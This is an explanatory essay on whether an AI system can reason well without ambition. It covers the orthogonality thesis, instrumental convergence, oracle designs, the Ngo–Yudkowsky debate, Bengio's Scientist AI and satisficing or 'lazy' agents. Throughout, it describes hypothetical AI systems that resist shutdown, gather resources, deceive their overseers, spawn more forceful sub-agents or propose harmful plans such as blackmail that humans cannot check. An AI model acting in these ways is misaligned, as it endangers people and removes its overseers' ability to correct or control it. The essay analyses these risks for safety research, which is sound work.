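# Whether an AI system can reason well and still lack ambition, and what its calm behaviour shows about its danger

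## What is meant by capability, disposition and ambition

A woman plays Risk, the board game of world conquest, with the same friends every month. She offers truces that she means to break, attacks whoever is weakest, and usually wins. At home she is patient with her children and gives way in most arguments. Her friends see no contradiction. They know from the game that she can plan a betrayal and time it well. They would be foolish to infer from this that she is inclined to betray people outside the game, or to infer from her kindness at home that she could not plan a betrayal.

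AI safety researchers have to distinguish a system's ability to reason from its ambition, and they know these systems far less well than people know their friends. A long-standing worry is that a machine able to reason and plan better than people would also pursue large-scale aims of its own and push people aside in the process. Others think a system can be skilled at reasoning without having the urge to do something large with that skill. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have sharpened the disagreement because in ordinary conversation they solve hard problems on request and then do nothing more until the next message.

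A system's *capability* is what it can do when it tries. Its *disposition* is what it is inclined to do across situations, including ones it has not yet met. *Ambition* is a disposition to pursue large or open-ended changes in the world, or to gather power and resources for a goal. *Surface behaviour* is what observers have seen a system say and do. None of these terms requires the system to have feelings or experiences.

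Observed behaviour is evidence about disposition, but the two can differ. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) recounts an experiment in which a simple program learned to open chests with keys. During training it did what its designers wanted. When they moved it to an environment with plenty of keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests. It had been inclined to gather keys throughout, but nobody could have seen this while keys were scarce. Thorstad thinks that examples like this depend on very simple systems and that broadly trained ones are less prone to such mistakes. He may be right, but the program still illustrates why good behaviour in familiar conditions doesn't guarantee good behaviour in new ones.

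The Risk player's friends fill the gap with what they know of people in general. Doing the same with a machine is riskier. Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that human minds form a small, tight cluster among all possible minds, so that even two very different people are similar, and that an artificial mind need not share any of the motives evolution gave us. He wrote before modern language models, which learn from human writing, and it is still unsettled how much they inherit of what human minds have in common.

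The question whether an AI system can reason well and still lack ambition therefore has three parts:

1. Is a highly capable system without ambition possible at all?
2. Is such a system what current training produces?
3. If a company had one, could anyone tell it apart from an ambitious system that had so far behaved calmly?

Philosophical argument can help a great deal in answering whether an AI system can reason well and still lack ambition. It can help much less with the question about training, because that answer depends on what developers do and may change when they change their methods. It is hard to tell an unambitious system from a patient, ambitious one, because the two might act identically in every situation that anyone has tried.

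### Intelligence and final goals

The best-known argument about possibility is Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis*, which claims that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. A final goal is something a system pursues for its own sake, whereas an instrumental goal is a step towards something else. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, and Bostrom pictures intelligence and final goals as the two axes of a graph, where a position on one does not fix the position on the other. A brilliant machine might care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or calculating more decimal places of pi.

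Bostrom's orthogonality thesis depends heavily on his definition of intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. Under that definition the thesis is fairly easy to support, since a search for the best plan can serve any goal. Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple system might have no room for complicated goals, and a clever system that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay clever for long. He also notes that the thesis is supported by David Hume's view that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire, though it does not depend on that view. It would be enough, for example, if a system could have standing desires strong enough to override any motivation its beliefs produced. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends the narrower claim that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist.

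People usually cite the orthogonality thesis as a reason for alarm, because it implies that a very intelligent machine would not necessarily be wise or kind. It is equally a reason to think that a mild superintelligence is possible. If goals can vary independently of intelligence, a system could plan better than any human, and its only goal could be to answer the question it is given within the time allowed and then stop.

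The possibility of such a system does not mean that anyone will build it. Bostrom says in a footnote that his claim is about logical possibility, and that giving a superintelligence a chosen goal might be very hard in practice. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises writers who suggest that hostile AI is likely merely because it is possible. The same criticism applies to optimists who argue this way about mild AI. Bostrom does think that a machine with a simple goal would be easier to make than one with human-like values, but a simple goal need not be modest. For example, "make as many paperclips as possible" is a very simple goal with no upper limit.

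Some critics think it is wrong to picture intelligence and goals as two axes that vary independently. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) traces this picture to classical decision theory, in which the variables for what a decision-maker knows are independent of the variables for what it values, and calls an absolute separation of the two highly unrealistic. Living things learn what they need to survive and flourish, so their intelligence has values built into it. This is a serious point about how minds come into being, but it is weaker as an objection to Bostrom's claim, because a pairing of intelligence and goals that evolution never produced might still be possible. The point matters most for training. If a system picks up its skills and inclinations in one process, a developer may not be able to choose them separately, even if every combination is possible in theory.

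### Does intelligence bring moral understanding with it?

Another objection is that a sufficiently intelligent system would see that some goals are not worth having. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the usual case for catastrophe relies on two notions of intelligence. People imagine something like human intelligence, only more of it, when they say that a superintelligence would escape human control, but a narrower skill at reaching whatever goal it already has when they say that it could have any goal. Human intelligence also includes the ability to step back from a task. An adult playing chess with a small child may decide that the point is for both of them to enjoy the game, and let the child win. Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved Go program. In the standard story, it can realise that it will not win if someone turns it off,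 and that killing all humans would improve its chances. They ask why it could never realise that some things matter more than winning at Go.

The philosopher Peter Railton supports the same conclusion with an argument about learning. Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, reports Railton's view that the capacities to respond properly to evidence and to moral considerations may have a common origin. Railton cites the cognitive deficits of psychopaths in support. If he is right, a developer could not easily remove the moral capacity from a generally intelligent system without damaging its other abilities.

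The standard reply is that a system can understand morality without caring about it. Dung grants that a superintelligence might answer moral questions better than any human being and write excellent ethics papers. If its only final goal were to make paperclips, it would still have no motive to act on those answers. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, describes such a machine considering whether to give up paperclips and preserve ecosystems instead. To compare the two goals it needs a standard, and its current standard is the number of paperclips. It therefore chooses the goal that will lead to more paperclips, which in nearly every case is the one it already has. Häggström allows for odd exceptions, such as when a stronger AI threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the machine adopts a new goal.

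Human beings do seem to revise their deepest aims, so the reply seems hasty. Dung answers that our final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody reasons themselves out of, or that people and machines may differ in this respect.

Häggström also says that for his argument to fail, there would have to be objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent system would have to be able to discover them, and knowing them would have to compel the system to act accordingly. He doubts that all of this is true but does not rule it out, and he admits that his own reasoning is a little circular because it assumes that stable final goals are possible. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards objective moral truths, and about 41% accepted or leaned towards a built-in link between moral judgement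 and motivation. Dung argues that even this link would not protect anyone. Philosophers who believe in it say that a person who calls killing wrong but feels no reluctance to kill is not making a sincere moral judgement. By the same reasoning, a machine could call killing wrong insincerely and then kill everyone.

On the question of possibility the reply seems to me​an adequate one.

It shows how a system could understand morality thoroughly and remain unmoved. It is a weaker objection to Railton's claim, which is about what intelligent systems will tend to be like when they learn in the ordinary way. Dung accepts that this claim is compatible with the orthogonality thesis as stated and conflicts only with its spirit. Researchers would need to study trained systems to find out whether moral concern does come with general ability.

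Even if the objection succeeded, it would not show that the machine would lack ambition. Häggström recalls a passage in Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence* about the possibility that the true morality is to maximise pleasure. A machine that obeyed this morality would have strong moral reasons to convert as much matter as it could, including human brains, into whatever yields the most pleasure per kilogram. A system that cared deeply about more familiar concerns, such as disease or poverty, might also want to change a great deal.

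### Why a harmless goal may not mean harmless conduct

Even a system with a modest final goal might seek resources and resist being switched off. Stephen Omohundro described the reason in 2008, and Bostrom developed it under the name *instrumental convergence*, the idea that systems with very different final goals would find many of the same means useful. A system will usually achieve more of its goal if it stays in operation, keeps that goal, reasons better and has more resources. Omohundro called the tendencies to pursue these means "basic drives" and expected them in advanced systems unless designers explicitly counteracted them. For example, a machine whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi could use more computers and has a reason to stop people from switching it off. Bostrom thinks that even the goal of making 32 paperclips might not be safe. After making them, a machine that always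 took the option with the highest expected value could keep acquiring resources to recheck the count, as long as checking did not interfere with anything else it valued. Such a machine might also cooperate with people only until it expected to do better without them. It is disputed how far these arguments apply to real systems. Thorstad points out that money would serve many of his own goals, but he still would not rob a bank.

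### How a language model acquires its dispositions

Bostrom's imagined machines start with a final goal, but nobody writes one into a language model. Its developers train a large neural network on an enormous amount of text until it is good at predicting what comes next. The text includes sermons, war memoirs, chess commentary and the speeches of fictional villains, so the model learns to continue all of them. At this stage it is very capable but has no settled character.

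The developers then train the model towards a character, usually that of a helpful and honest assistant who declines certain requests. They show it examples of good answers, and people or other models rate the answers it produces. Next, the developers use reinforcement learning on tasks. The model attempts a mathematical problem or a piece of programming, a scorer (a program or model) decides whether the attempt counts as a success, and training makes whatever led to success more likely in future. Developers now also use this method to train *agents*, which are AI systems that take actions with tools over many steps. In practice the stages can overlap or repeat. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, describes this kind of reinforcement learning as a recent and computationally intensive addition to the basic recipe of predicting text.

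The stages matter because they may push a model's dispositions in different directions. Dung sees reinforcement learning as some evidence for the orthogonality thesis, because developers can train a system to excel at almost any reward they specify. Game-playing programs, for example, have learned to go round in circles indefinitely because circling collected points. But he leaves open whether just any reward could produce the broad ability to handle real-world tasks. He is also unsure what would count as the final goal of a system that learned in some other way, and mentions the view that systems trained purely to match examples cannot have goals at all. A language model learns both by matching examples and from rewards, so we can't safely infer its dispositions from either the paperclip machine or a pure text predictor.

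The balance between the stages is also shifting. Human feedback is slow and expensive to collect, so Genewein and colleagues expect developers to move towards systems that work for longer with fewer corrections. Such systems would have to rely more on whatever objectives they acquired in training, which the researchers think raises the risk that the systems will pursue instrumental goals in ways nobody intended.

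## A planner that only answers questions

Developers could avoid some of that risk by building a system that never works on its own. If researchers ask it for a plan to cure cancer, it writes the plan and does nothing more until someone asks another question. AI safety researchers call such a system an *oracle*. It cannot hire chemists, buy equipment or copy itself to another computer, and it gives no sign of wanting a cure or anything else. If it could also plan better than any human scientist, it would be a superhuman reasoner without ambition.

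An oracle could be unsafe for two reasons. It might have aims that nobody notices because it only writes, and shape its answers to further them. Or it might have no aims and still write a plan that does terrible harm when people carry it out. A design that removes one danger can leave the other in place.

### Deep and shallow problem-solving

In September 2021 Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in written conversations on Discord about how far a system can be intelligent without having agency. Ngo is an AI safety researcher. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which set up the conversations, and he expects advanced AI to kill everyone if developers carry on as they are. His MIRI colleague Nate Soares moderated. Ngo used "agency" to mean, roughly, having large-scale motivations and being able to pursue them for a long time, which is close to ambition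 plus the skill to act on it.

They wanted to know whether an AI could be useful enough to prevent a global disaster and still be safe. Yudkowsky thought that once one company could build an AI capable of destroying the world, many others would be able to within about three months to two years. In his view, someone would have to use an early system to prevent this, a step he called a *pivotal act*. His stock example was building microscopic machines that melt all the world's GPUs, the chips that run AI, though he said he didn't actually plan to do this.

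Ngo thought that a system that had mainly learned to make predictions would lack much of the mental machinery people use to pursue goals, because its training never required it. An AI that learned to prove theorems could become far better than any mathematician without having any goals about the world outside mathematics. He saw GPT-3, the language model OpenAI had released the year before, as some evidence for this, because it could do a range of reasoning tasks but was hardly agentic.

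Ngo then explained why intelligence and agency go together in people. Human beings evolved by staying alive all day in harsh surroundings, in societies that rewarded those who sought power. Their genes also carry so little knowledge that each child has to learn from scratch what its parents knew. Evolution did very little to make people good at science, so a machine that matches Einstein at science should be much easier to build than one that is equally good at taking over the world. Ngo concluded that AI systems would probably be far better than people at research, including research on AI safety, before they became dangerously good at seeking power. Developers might even be able to widen that gap. For example, an agent that had only run experiments lasting a few days might forget what it was doing after a month, because it had never needed a long memory.

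Yudkowsky asked readers not to treat any one of his replies as his main argument, because he had fitted them to Ngo's questions. In one reply, he said that solving a hard problem means searching through possible actions, working out where each would lead, and picking one that leads to a good result, whether that is a proof, a flint axe or a coup. People prove theorems with brains that evolved for making axes and dealing with other people, so he concluded that the underlying ability must be very general. As an analogy, he said that nobody can build a system that drives red cars superbly but has no idea how to drive blue ones, because the two skills have too much in common. A developer might train the system to refuse to drive blue cars, but it would still know how. GPT-3 did not change his mind, because he thought it seemed so passive only because it relied on a vast number of shallow, memorised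 patterns.

Yudkowsky made an exception for formal mathematics. A computer can check a formal proof, so nobody has to understand it or trust its author, and he thought a superhuman theorem-prover without agency might well be possible. Science seemed much more dangerous to him, because a scientist has to form hypotheses about the real world and design experiments that would distinguish between them, which is already a kind of planning. Analysing data from a particle collider that the system had neither built nor run would fall somewhere in between. But he couldn't think of any pivotal act that needed only the safer skills.

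Yudkowsky also warned that people who don't know how a skill works tend to overestimate how separate it is from other skills. Ngo answered that ignorance can also make us lump skills together. Yudkowsky agreed, and added that someone who knew nothing about eyes and ears would probably assume that any creature able to see could also hear. So our ignorance of how intelligence works does not favour either of them. The comparison with cars cannot settle the matter either, because they disagreed about whether science and seizing power are as alike as red and blue cars.

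The comparison is also mainly about capability. Yudkowsky said that a system could keep driving red cars and never drive a blue one. Even if he was right about the deep patterns, it would follow only that a brilliant AI scientist could plan a takeover, not that it would be inclined to. He feared that its skills might end up directed at a takeover by accident, somewhere in billions of numbers that nobody can read. That is a reason for caution, but it is a weaker claim than that intelligence brings ambition.

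### Where the danger lies in a plan

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, later summarised the debate and went through his summary with Yudkowsky. One of Ngo's suggestions was a general AI that states plans and leaves people to carry them out. Yudkowsky thought this would hardly help. He argued that people following a plan powerful enough to save the world would be doing something enormously powerful. If the plan serves a goal slightly different from the one they meant, and they don't understand it well enough to notice, it can kill them. His example was a design for microscopic machines with megabytes of instructions for placing atoms, which no person could check. He thought a plan too weak to do any damage would be safe but useless.

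Raymond Arnold's *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* (2022) explains how an oracle could produce dangerous plans without secretly wanting anything. The post is a partly fictional version of a conversation between Arnold and John Wentworth, who also works on AI safety. Wentworth asks Arnold to imagine every possible plan for curing cancer, ranked by how likely it is to work. Most plans do nothing useful and rank at the bottom. Most of the plans near the top involve getting resources, since a project with more money, laboratories and influence is more likely to succeed. There are far more ways to get resources that hurt people than ways that respect everything people care about, because "gain resources" is a simple idea and human values are very complicated. Harmless plans are therefore rare among the plans that work.

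Wentworth argues that the difficulty is already present in the search for a plan, before any agent chooses a plan or acts on it. It will therefore arise for an oracle that prints the plan just as it does for an agent that carries it out.

Arnold has two doubts about the optimistic proposal that a researcher could read the plans and throw away the bad ones. She might not be able to tell which ones were bad, and she might have to read an enormous number before she found a good one. People imagine asking for a hundred plans and finding about fifty reasonable, but good plans may be far rarer.

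Commenters on the post disagreed about how much this rarity matters. One of them measured it in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question that halves the number of candidates. Picking out a one-in-a-hundred plan takes about 7 bits, and picking out a one-in-ten-billion plan takes only about 33. A critic replied that if one plan in a hundred million is good and each takes ten hours to judge, the researcher will need about 100,000 years to find a good one. The first commenter answered that people don't have to wait for a perfect example. In one well-known experiment, people taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by repeatedly saying which of two attempts looked better, and the robot improved step by step.

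This seems a good answer to the worry about rarity, but not to the worry about judgement. Anyone can see which of two attempts looks more like a backflip, but with two plans for curing cancer, people would often be judging which one looks more reasonable. Arnold suspects that training an oracle to produce reasonable-looking plans might teach it to produce plans whose faults don't show. A real system also wouldn't draw its plans at random from all possible plans. A language model starts from what people have written, and most human plans for curing cancer involve grant applications and clinical trials. The counting argument is strongest where human plans run out, because a search then has to go far beyond anything people have tried or understood.

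Shah accepted that powerful plans require reasoning about consequences and that this reasoning is what makes them frightening, but he was more hopeful than Yudkowsky. If a system only states its plans, a plan can cause a catastrophe only if it is complicated enough to fool the people who carry it out. Shah thought there was a fair chance that this would keep people safe up to the level of AI intelligence needed for a pivotal act. He also expected AI systems to become less shallow gradually, which would give people more time to notice that they had stopped understanding the plans. He took Yudkowsky to expect a sharper change.

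### Winning at chess instead of curing cancer

In a comment below Arnold's post, Ngo proposed testing the argument by replacing "cure cancer" with "win a chess game against a grandmaster" throughout. The conclusion is then plainly false, because people have built programs that beat grandmasters and the programs have not tried to gain power. Ngo also considered harder tasks. He thought that the argument very likely failed for writing a poem as good as Shakespeare's, and he guessed that it failed for solving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics. He was willing to suppose that it worked for taking over the galaxy. His list also included tasks between these extremes, such as founding a billion-dollar company, curing cancer and taking over the United States. The argument has the same structure in every case, so something other than its structure has to explain where the danger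 begins.

It cannot be search itself, because a chess program searches too. In outline, the program takes the present position, lists the legal moves, lists the opponent's legal replies to each, and continues for as many moves as time allows. It scores the position at the end of each line and chooses the move that leads to the best score it can force. Some of its plans are ruthless, such as giving up its queen or leading a human opponent into a trap fifteen moves deep.

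The program is harmless because its search contains only board positions. It can evaluate moving a bishop, but not bribing the opponent or being switched off, because no arrangement of pieces represents either. If someone tips the board over during a game, the program does nothing to stop them, because its model doesn't include the room where the game is taking place. Its designers can also state exactly what counts as winning, and anyone can check that its output is a legal move.

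A general reasoner that knew about the outside world would have many more options for the same task. One commenter imagined asking an oracle for the plan most likely to beat the grandmaster. It might tell the player to ask him, before the game, how his trip to Madrid went. The grandmaster would realise that his opponent knew about his affair, and would deliberately lose. Other commenters suggested buying a strong chess program, gathering more computers or drugging the grandmaster. All of these are good plans if winning is the only thing that counts.

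Ngo agreed that a very intelligent and very agentic AI would do undesirable things if someone asked it to win at chess. He thought this was weak evidence, because such an AI would do undesirable things with almost any task. He wanted to know how agentic the *first* AI able to do a task would have to be. Fairly simple programs can beat people at chess because people are poor at many kinds of abstract thinking. He thought systems less agentic than people could also beat them at some kinds of science for the same reason.

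A commenter suggested that safety depends on how difficult a task is and how isolated it is from the real world. Chess and the Riemann hypothesis are equally isolated, but chess is fairly easy for a computer and the Riemann hypothesis is very difficult. Founding a large company is difficult and also involves customers, rivals and the law. Ngo found this sensible but asked why danger should begin at one particular level of difficulty rather than at half or ten times that level, and nobody gave him an exact answer.

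Curing cancer involves tasks at different points on such a scale. Searching for a molecule that binds to a certain protein is quite like chess, because researchers can describe the possible molecules and the score they want. Running a trial with thousands of patients in several countries is more like founding a company. A hospital could use a narrow system for the molecules and leave the trial to people, and the argument from plan search would then apply only weakly. It applies much more strongly to an oracle that takes on the whole project and knows about patients, regulators and rival laboratories.

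### Does skill at long tasks bring wants with it?

Soares also commented on Arnold's post, objecting that the world is too complicated for anyone to get a complete plan in advance. The next step after each experiment depends on its result, and ten experiments in a row with three possible results each give 59,049 sequences of results. After a surprise, the scientist may also have to change how she thinks about the whole problem, and a complete plan would have to include that new thinking for every possible surprise.

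Soares therefore thought that an oracle asked for something really hard could respond in only four ways. It might report that it found no plan, or that it ran out of time and memory, and either answer would be useless. It might give a plan that involves running some other reasoning system, which would react to events as they came, and people would then have to make that system safe. Or it might ask for new observations at every step and give one instruction at a time. The oracle would then be steering the project itself, and calling it an oracle would reassure people without making it safer.

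He allowed that a cure for cancer might not be this hard, because a huge amount of fast trial and error could be enough. Commenters also asked whether general advice could replace a detailed plan. They argued about whether a perfect chess book could let a beginner beat Magnus Carlsen, for many years the world's best player. One was sure it couldn't, because the beginner would still calculate too slowly and overlook too much. Another thought the book might teach a hundred powerful ideas that no player has thought of yet. If such books are possible, an oracle could teach people and leave them to react to events.

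In 2023 Soares made a broader claim, in reply to people who said that language models had turned out not to want very much and asked when those who predicted ambitious agents would change their minds. He said that language models were also bad at long tasks, such as large and novel engineering projects, and that these were more or less the same fact. He said that an AI wants an outcome *in the behaviourist sense* if it brings that outcome about from many different starting points and despite many kinds of obstacles. He was making no claim about the AI's feelings or inner workings. We might start to say that a blender wants to blend apples if it spat out an orange, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

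Long tasks in the real world keep going wrong in unexpected ways. To finish them, a system has to keep returning to its target instead of switching to something new at each obstacle, and a system that does this wants the target in Soares's sense. He thought this connection between finishing long tasks and wanting was almost true by definition, though a matter of degree.

He also claimed, with what he admitted was even less argument, that the target the system pursues need not be the one its developers trained it for. Evolution selected human beings for having descendants, and an observer of early humans might have thought that they wanted descendants. Once people invented contraception, it became clear that they had wanted sex, good food and the admiration of their friends, which had led to descendants in the conditions of the time. An AI that had become excellent at overcoming obstacles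 to reaching an unintended target would treat its developers' attempt to switch it off as another obstacle.

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thought that Soares had overstated the connection. A system that is good at answering the question "Which action would produce the most X?" may be just as good at answering it about Y. If so, it is hard to see why we should say that the system wants X. It may simply be good at working out which actions lead to which outcomes. The Risk player's friends could ask her how to conquer Asia on Monday and how to defend it on Tuesday, and she could give excellent advice both times.

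Someone else in the discussion pointed out that he could think up plans for destroying the world without wanting to destroy it. A defender of Soares replied that Soares had claimed only that a system good at hard problems must want something, not that it must want the particular thing it plans for, and that a person who thinks up such a plan does want something, such as to win the argument. This is a fair defence of what Soares wrote, but it concedes a lot, because an oracle that wanted only to answer the question in front of it would satisfy his claim and be very nearly the unambitious reasoner that people hope for. Another commenter added that an oracle able to explain how to get round an obstacle might do nothing if an obstacle kept it from giving the explanation.

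Christiano's second objection concerned *prompts*, the instructions that users give a language model. A model prompted to achieve something and connected to suitable tools already suggests ways around obstacles and often succeeds, so by Soares's definition it wants the outcome. But the user can change what it wants by typing a different prompt, and the usual arguments for catastrophe depend on wants that people cannot control or test. Christiano accused Soares of switching between these two meanings of "want". A commenter who mostly agreed with Soares answered that a want people can choose and inspect is still a want, and that whether future systems will have such wants is a separate question.

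The two sides' views were then closer than they had seemed. Doubters of Soares's claim pointed out that in the language-model agents of 2023, human programmers had written the part that kept the system on course, and anyone could read its intermediate goals because the model wrote them down. One doubter accepted that this reassurance would disappear if most of an agent's skill came to depend on reinforcement learning. Christiano expected that a system that earns high reward in many situations would be especially likely to want reward, or something that usually goes with it. He thought this tendency would grow with general competence and had no special connection with long tasks. Developers have since relied much more on reinforcement learning, so examining the models can now partly answer whether their wants have grown along with their skill.

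Another way to avoid long-term wants might be to ask for one step at a time. A company could ask a model every hour what to do next, and have a person rate each hour's work by how much it seems to help with a six-month goal. The model might then learn to want only good hourly ratings. But the company and the model together would still be pursuing the six-month goal, much as a business can follow a ten-year strategy with employees who mostly want to please their managers. So before applying Soares's definition, we need to decide whether to apply it to the model alone or to the company and model together, since even a part that wants nothing can belong to a system that pursues a goal.

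The task also matters. One commenter described an oracle that designs a fusion power station and explains how to obtain the raw materials and manage the project. The oracle answers once and stops, so it meets no surprises along the way and doesn't show the persistence that Soares described. Someone else replied that a good design has to anticipate obstacles, so the oracle might imagine and overcome them in its calculations, using much the same thinking as an agent. Even then, it wouldn't have shown that it wants anything in the behaviourist sense, which depends on what a system brings about. Soares's claim is convincing for whole systems that succeed in a surprising world over a long time, but we can infer much less from it about an oracle that writes a design, however clever the design is.

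### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, a 2025 paper by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposes a system of this kind called *Scientist AI*. Bengio is one of the scientists who developed the neural networks behind modern AI. One part of the proposed system is a model of the world, which produces theories about what causes what to explain the data. The other part uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. For example, a user might ask how likely a certain drug is to shrink a certain tumour and receive the answer 12%. The system has no goals that last from one question to the next and no awareness of its own situation.

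Bengio and colleagues think that agency requires three things, and they weaken two of them to make Scientist AI safer. It has no preferred state of the world to aim for, and it can only calculate probabilities. They think that a language model that has only learned to predict text is not directed at a goal either, but it models what people write, whereas Scientist AI is supposed to model the world they write about.

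Human writing is full of people who want things, and a system that learns by imitating it might pick up their wants. The designers of Scientist AI therefore mean to have it separate claims from facts. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a company stating on a certain date that its product is safe. Scientist AI would take it as a fact that the company made the statement, and would treat the product's safety as a separate question. Similarly, it could learn that a person longs for power and use this to predict what he will do, without acquiring the same desire.

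An honest predictor might still learn to interfere with the world. Suppose it announces that a bank will probably fail by Friday, and the bank fails because customers read this and withdraw their money. If the developers reward the predictor because the forecast came true, they are rewarding it for helping to cause the failure. After enough such training, it might favour forecasts that make themselves come true. To prevent this, the designers propose *consequence invariance*, which means that training rewards the system only for how well its hypotheses explain the evidence, and never for what its answers bring about in the world.

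Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, in June 2025 to develop the idea. According to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, it planned to demonstrate the method with openly available models, then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for a version as large as the leading systems. In July 2026 LawZero released a paper with a mathematical argument for the design's safety. According to LawZero's announcement, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the predictor could cause serious harm only by being dishonest in a coordinated way across many separate answers. LawZero argues that nothing in the training pushes it towards this, so under certain stated conditions the chance that training produces a dangerous system is extremely small.

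This is real progress on the worry about hidden aims, because it replaces a hope about what training produces with conditions that other researchers can examine. But LawZero is describing its own result, and a proof about a training method applies to an actual system only if that system meets the conditions. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* describes the system as still being built. It is also unclear whether a predictor of this kind can keep up with systems that learn by acting. In 2021 Yudkowsky objected to a similar idea, a system that only predicts text. He said it would need the abilities of a clever planner to predict text about clever planning. The same may be true of a predictor that has to work out a scheming opponent's next move. LawZero could accept this, since its design is meant to keep a system from wanting things, not to make it less capable.

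Scientist AI might also help with the dangerous plans that worried Wentworth. A researcher could give it a plan for curing cancer and ask how likely the plan is to kill anyone. *AI Safety* describes a similar arrangement, in which an agent proposes to install software and the predictor estimates what would happen. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) notes that Scientist AI could, in principle, act as a guardrail for any agent, however it was built. Bengio has said that the guardrail would need to be at least as intelligent as the agent it monitors. Even then it would make some mistakes, and a powerful search for plans that it rates as safe would tend to find the ones it had misjudged.

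The most obvious objection is that people would turn the predictor's answers into actions, and they could do so without changing the predictor. A short program could list the actions open to a company, ask the predictor how likely each one is to double the company's profits within a year, carry out the one with the highest probability, report the result, and repeat. The company would then have an agent that pursued profit with superhuman foresight, although the predictor itself would have no goals. Bengio and colleagues recognise that someone could deliberately modify Scientist AI into an agent, and discuss how to reduce that risk. LawZero intends to leave any actions to separate code that people can inspect, with a guardrail that withholds answers it judges too dangerous.

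Those protections work only while the owner keeps them in place. Ngo thought plenty of people would be willing to use even a limited system for things that could destroy the world. Bengio similarly warns in CBS News' interview *We're racing towards huge dangers* that intelligence can serve people's terrible goals as well as an AI's. An owner could also build the profit-seeking program without being malicious. Agents that act for their users save them work, and a company whose competitors had such agents would have a strong reason to connect its predictor to its bank account.

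## Agents built or trained not to try too hard

Companies that connect AI systems to their bank accounts could at least choose agents that stop once they have done a job well enough. Most people work this way. Someone who needs a birthday cake buys a decent one nearby instead of visiting every baker in the city. An agent with the same habit could be very capable and still lack ambition, because it would have no use for extra money or computers that made its success only slightly more certain.

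An invented example shows how hard it is to specify this habit. An agent has a single task, worth 1 if it finishes and 0 if it doesn't. Plan A is to start work at once, which succeeds with probability 0.95. Plan B is to acquire extra computers and money first, which raises the probability to 0.97. A *maximiser*, which always takes the option with the highest expected value, chooses plan B. It gathers resources even though its goal is small and they raise its chance of success by only 0.02.

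A *satisficer* accepts any option that is good enough. With a threshold of 0.9 it would accept either plan, so whether it gathers resources depends on something else in its design, such as the order in which it considers plans. Designers could instead penalise the agent for gathering resources. A penalty of 0.03 brings plan B down to 0.94, and even a maximiser then prefers plan A.

The penalty has to be larger than the advantage of gathering resources, which may grow with the agent's abilities. If a cleverer agent could turn the same resources into a 0.99 chance of success, plan B would be worth 0.96 after the penalty, and the agent would again prefer it. The designers would also have to foresee every way of gathering resources. Suppose plan C is to set up a second, more forceful agent that takes whatever it needs and succeeds with probability 0.96. If the penalty covers only what the original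 agent acquires for itself, plan C scores higher than plan A and also passes the satisficer's threshold.

*Laziness in AI*, a forum post, proposes penalising effort by making part of an agent's score depend on not working hard. Half of that part would depend on the next hour, a quarter on the hour after that, and so on, so three quiet hours would earn the agent 87.5% of it. A commenter suggested measuring effort in energy. An agent with the goal of making people smile could speak kindly to them or wire their facial muscles into permanent smiles. Wiring takes far more energy, so a lazy agent might choose the kind words. But the penalty helps in this example only because the harmful plan takes more energy. Copying someone's exam answers takes less energy than studying, so a lazy agent would prefer to copy.

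### Yudkowsky and Soares on laziness

*It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness* is part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book about the danger of superhuman AI, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It describes a question they put to people who claim to have no vast ambitions. Suppose you found a lamp with a friendly genie who gave you what you really wanted and truthfully listed the side effects, starting with those you would mind most. Could someone talk you into asking the genie to wipe out malaria?

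*Can we just train AIs to be more passive and docile?* argues that a lazy person is not necessarily easily satisfied. Most people who seem lazy, it says, have never had an easy way to make a billion dollars or to create cheap servants much cleverer than themselves, and most people could probably be talked into taking such a chance. Many who seem lazy also compete hard at board games. We see that such people don't do large things, but we may be mistaking a lack of options for a lack of desire.

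This is a good warning about judging disposition from surface behaviour. But besides effort, the genie removes the risk of failure, unpleasant surprises and any need to force people to cooperate. A woman who would gladly wish malaria away might refuse to overthrow a government to get rid of it. Her answer to the genie doesn't show what she would do if ending malaria meant harming people. If she is safe to be around, that may be due more to her scruples than to her laziness. A lazy AI without scruples would be much less reassuring than she is.

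Yudkowsky and Soares then imagine a very lazy person who has a chance to create a much harder-working servant. She would take it, because the servant would do all her work from then on. Even an agent that didn't mind work, and stopped when it had finished, might find it just as easy to build a servant as to do the job. In *Can we just make it lazy?*, they say such an agent would not even object to curing its own laziness, provided there was a lazy way to do it. They say a satisficing AI is not a "stable equilibrium", meaning that it has no reason to make sure that it, or anything it builds, stays lazy.

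A reader can check the steps of the servant and genie arguments, but what they write about companies is partly a report and partly a forecast. They say that some AI systems have acted a bit lazy and that companies retrained them to push harder, but they name no example. They expect this to continue because users want their requests met and because harder work, such as developing medical cures, takes more and more initiative. They think no company would want to spoil a profitable agent such as OpenAI's o1, which is noted for its persistence. The commercial reasoning is convincing even without the claim about past retraining, although a company might still pay to make its agent milder if customers feared what a tireless one would do.

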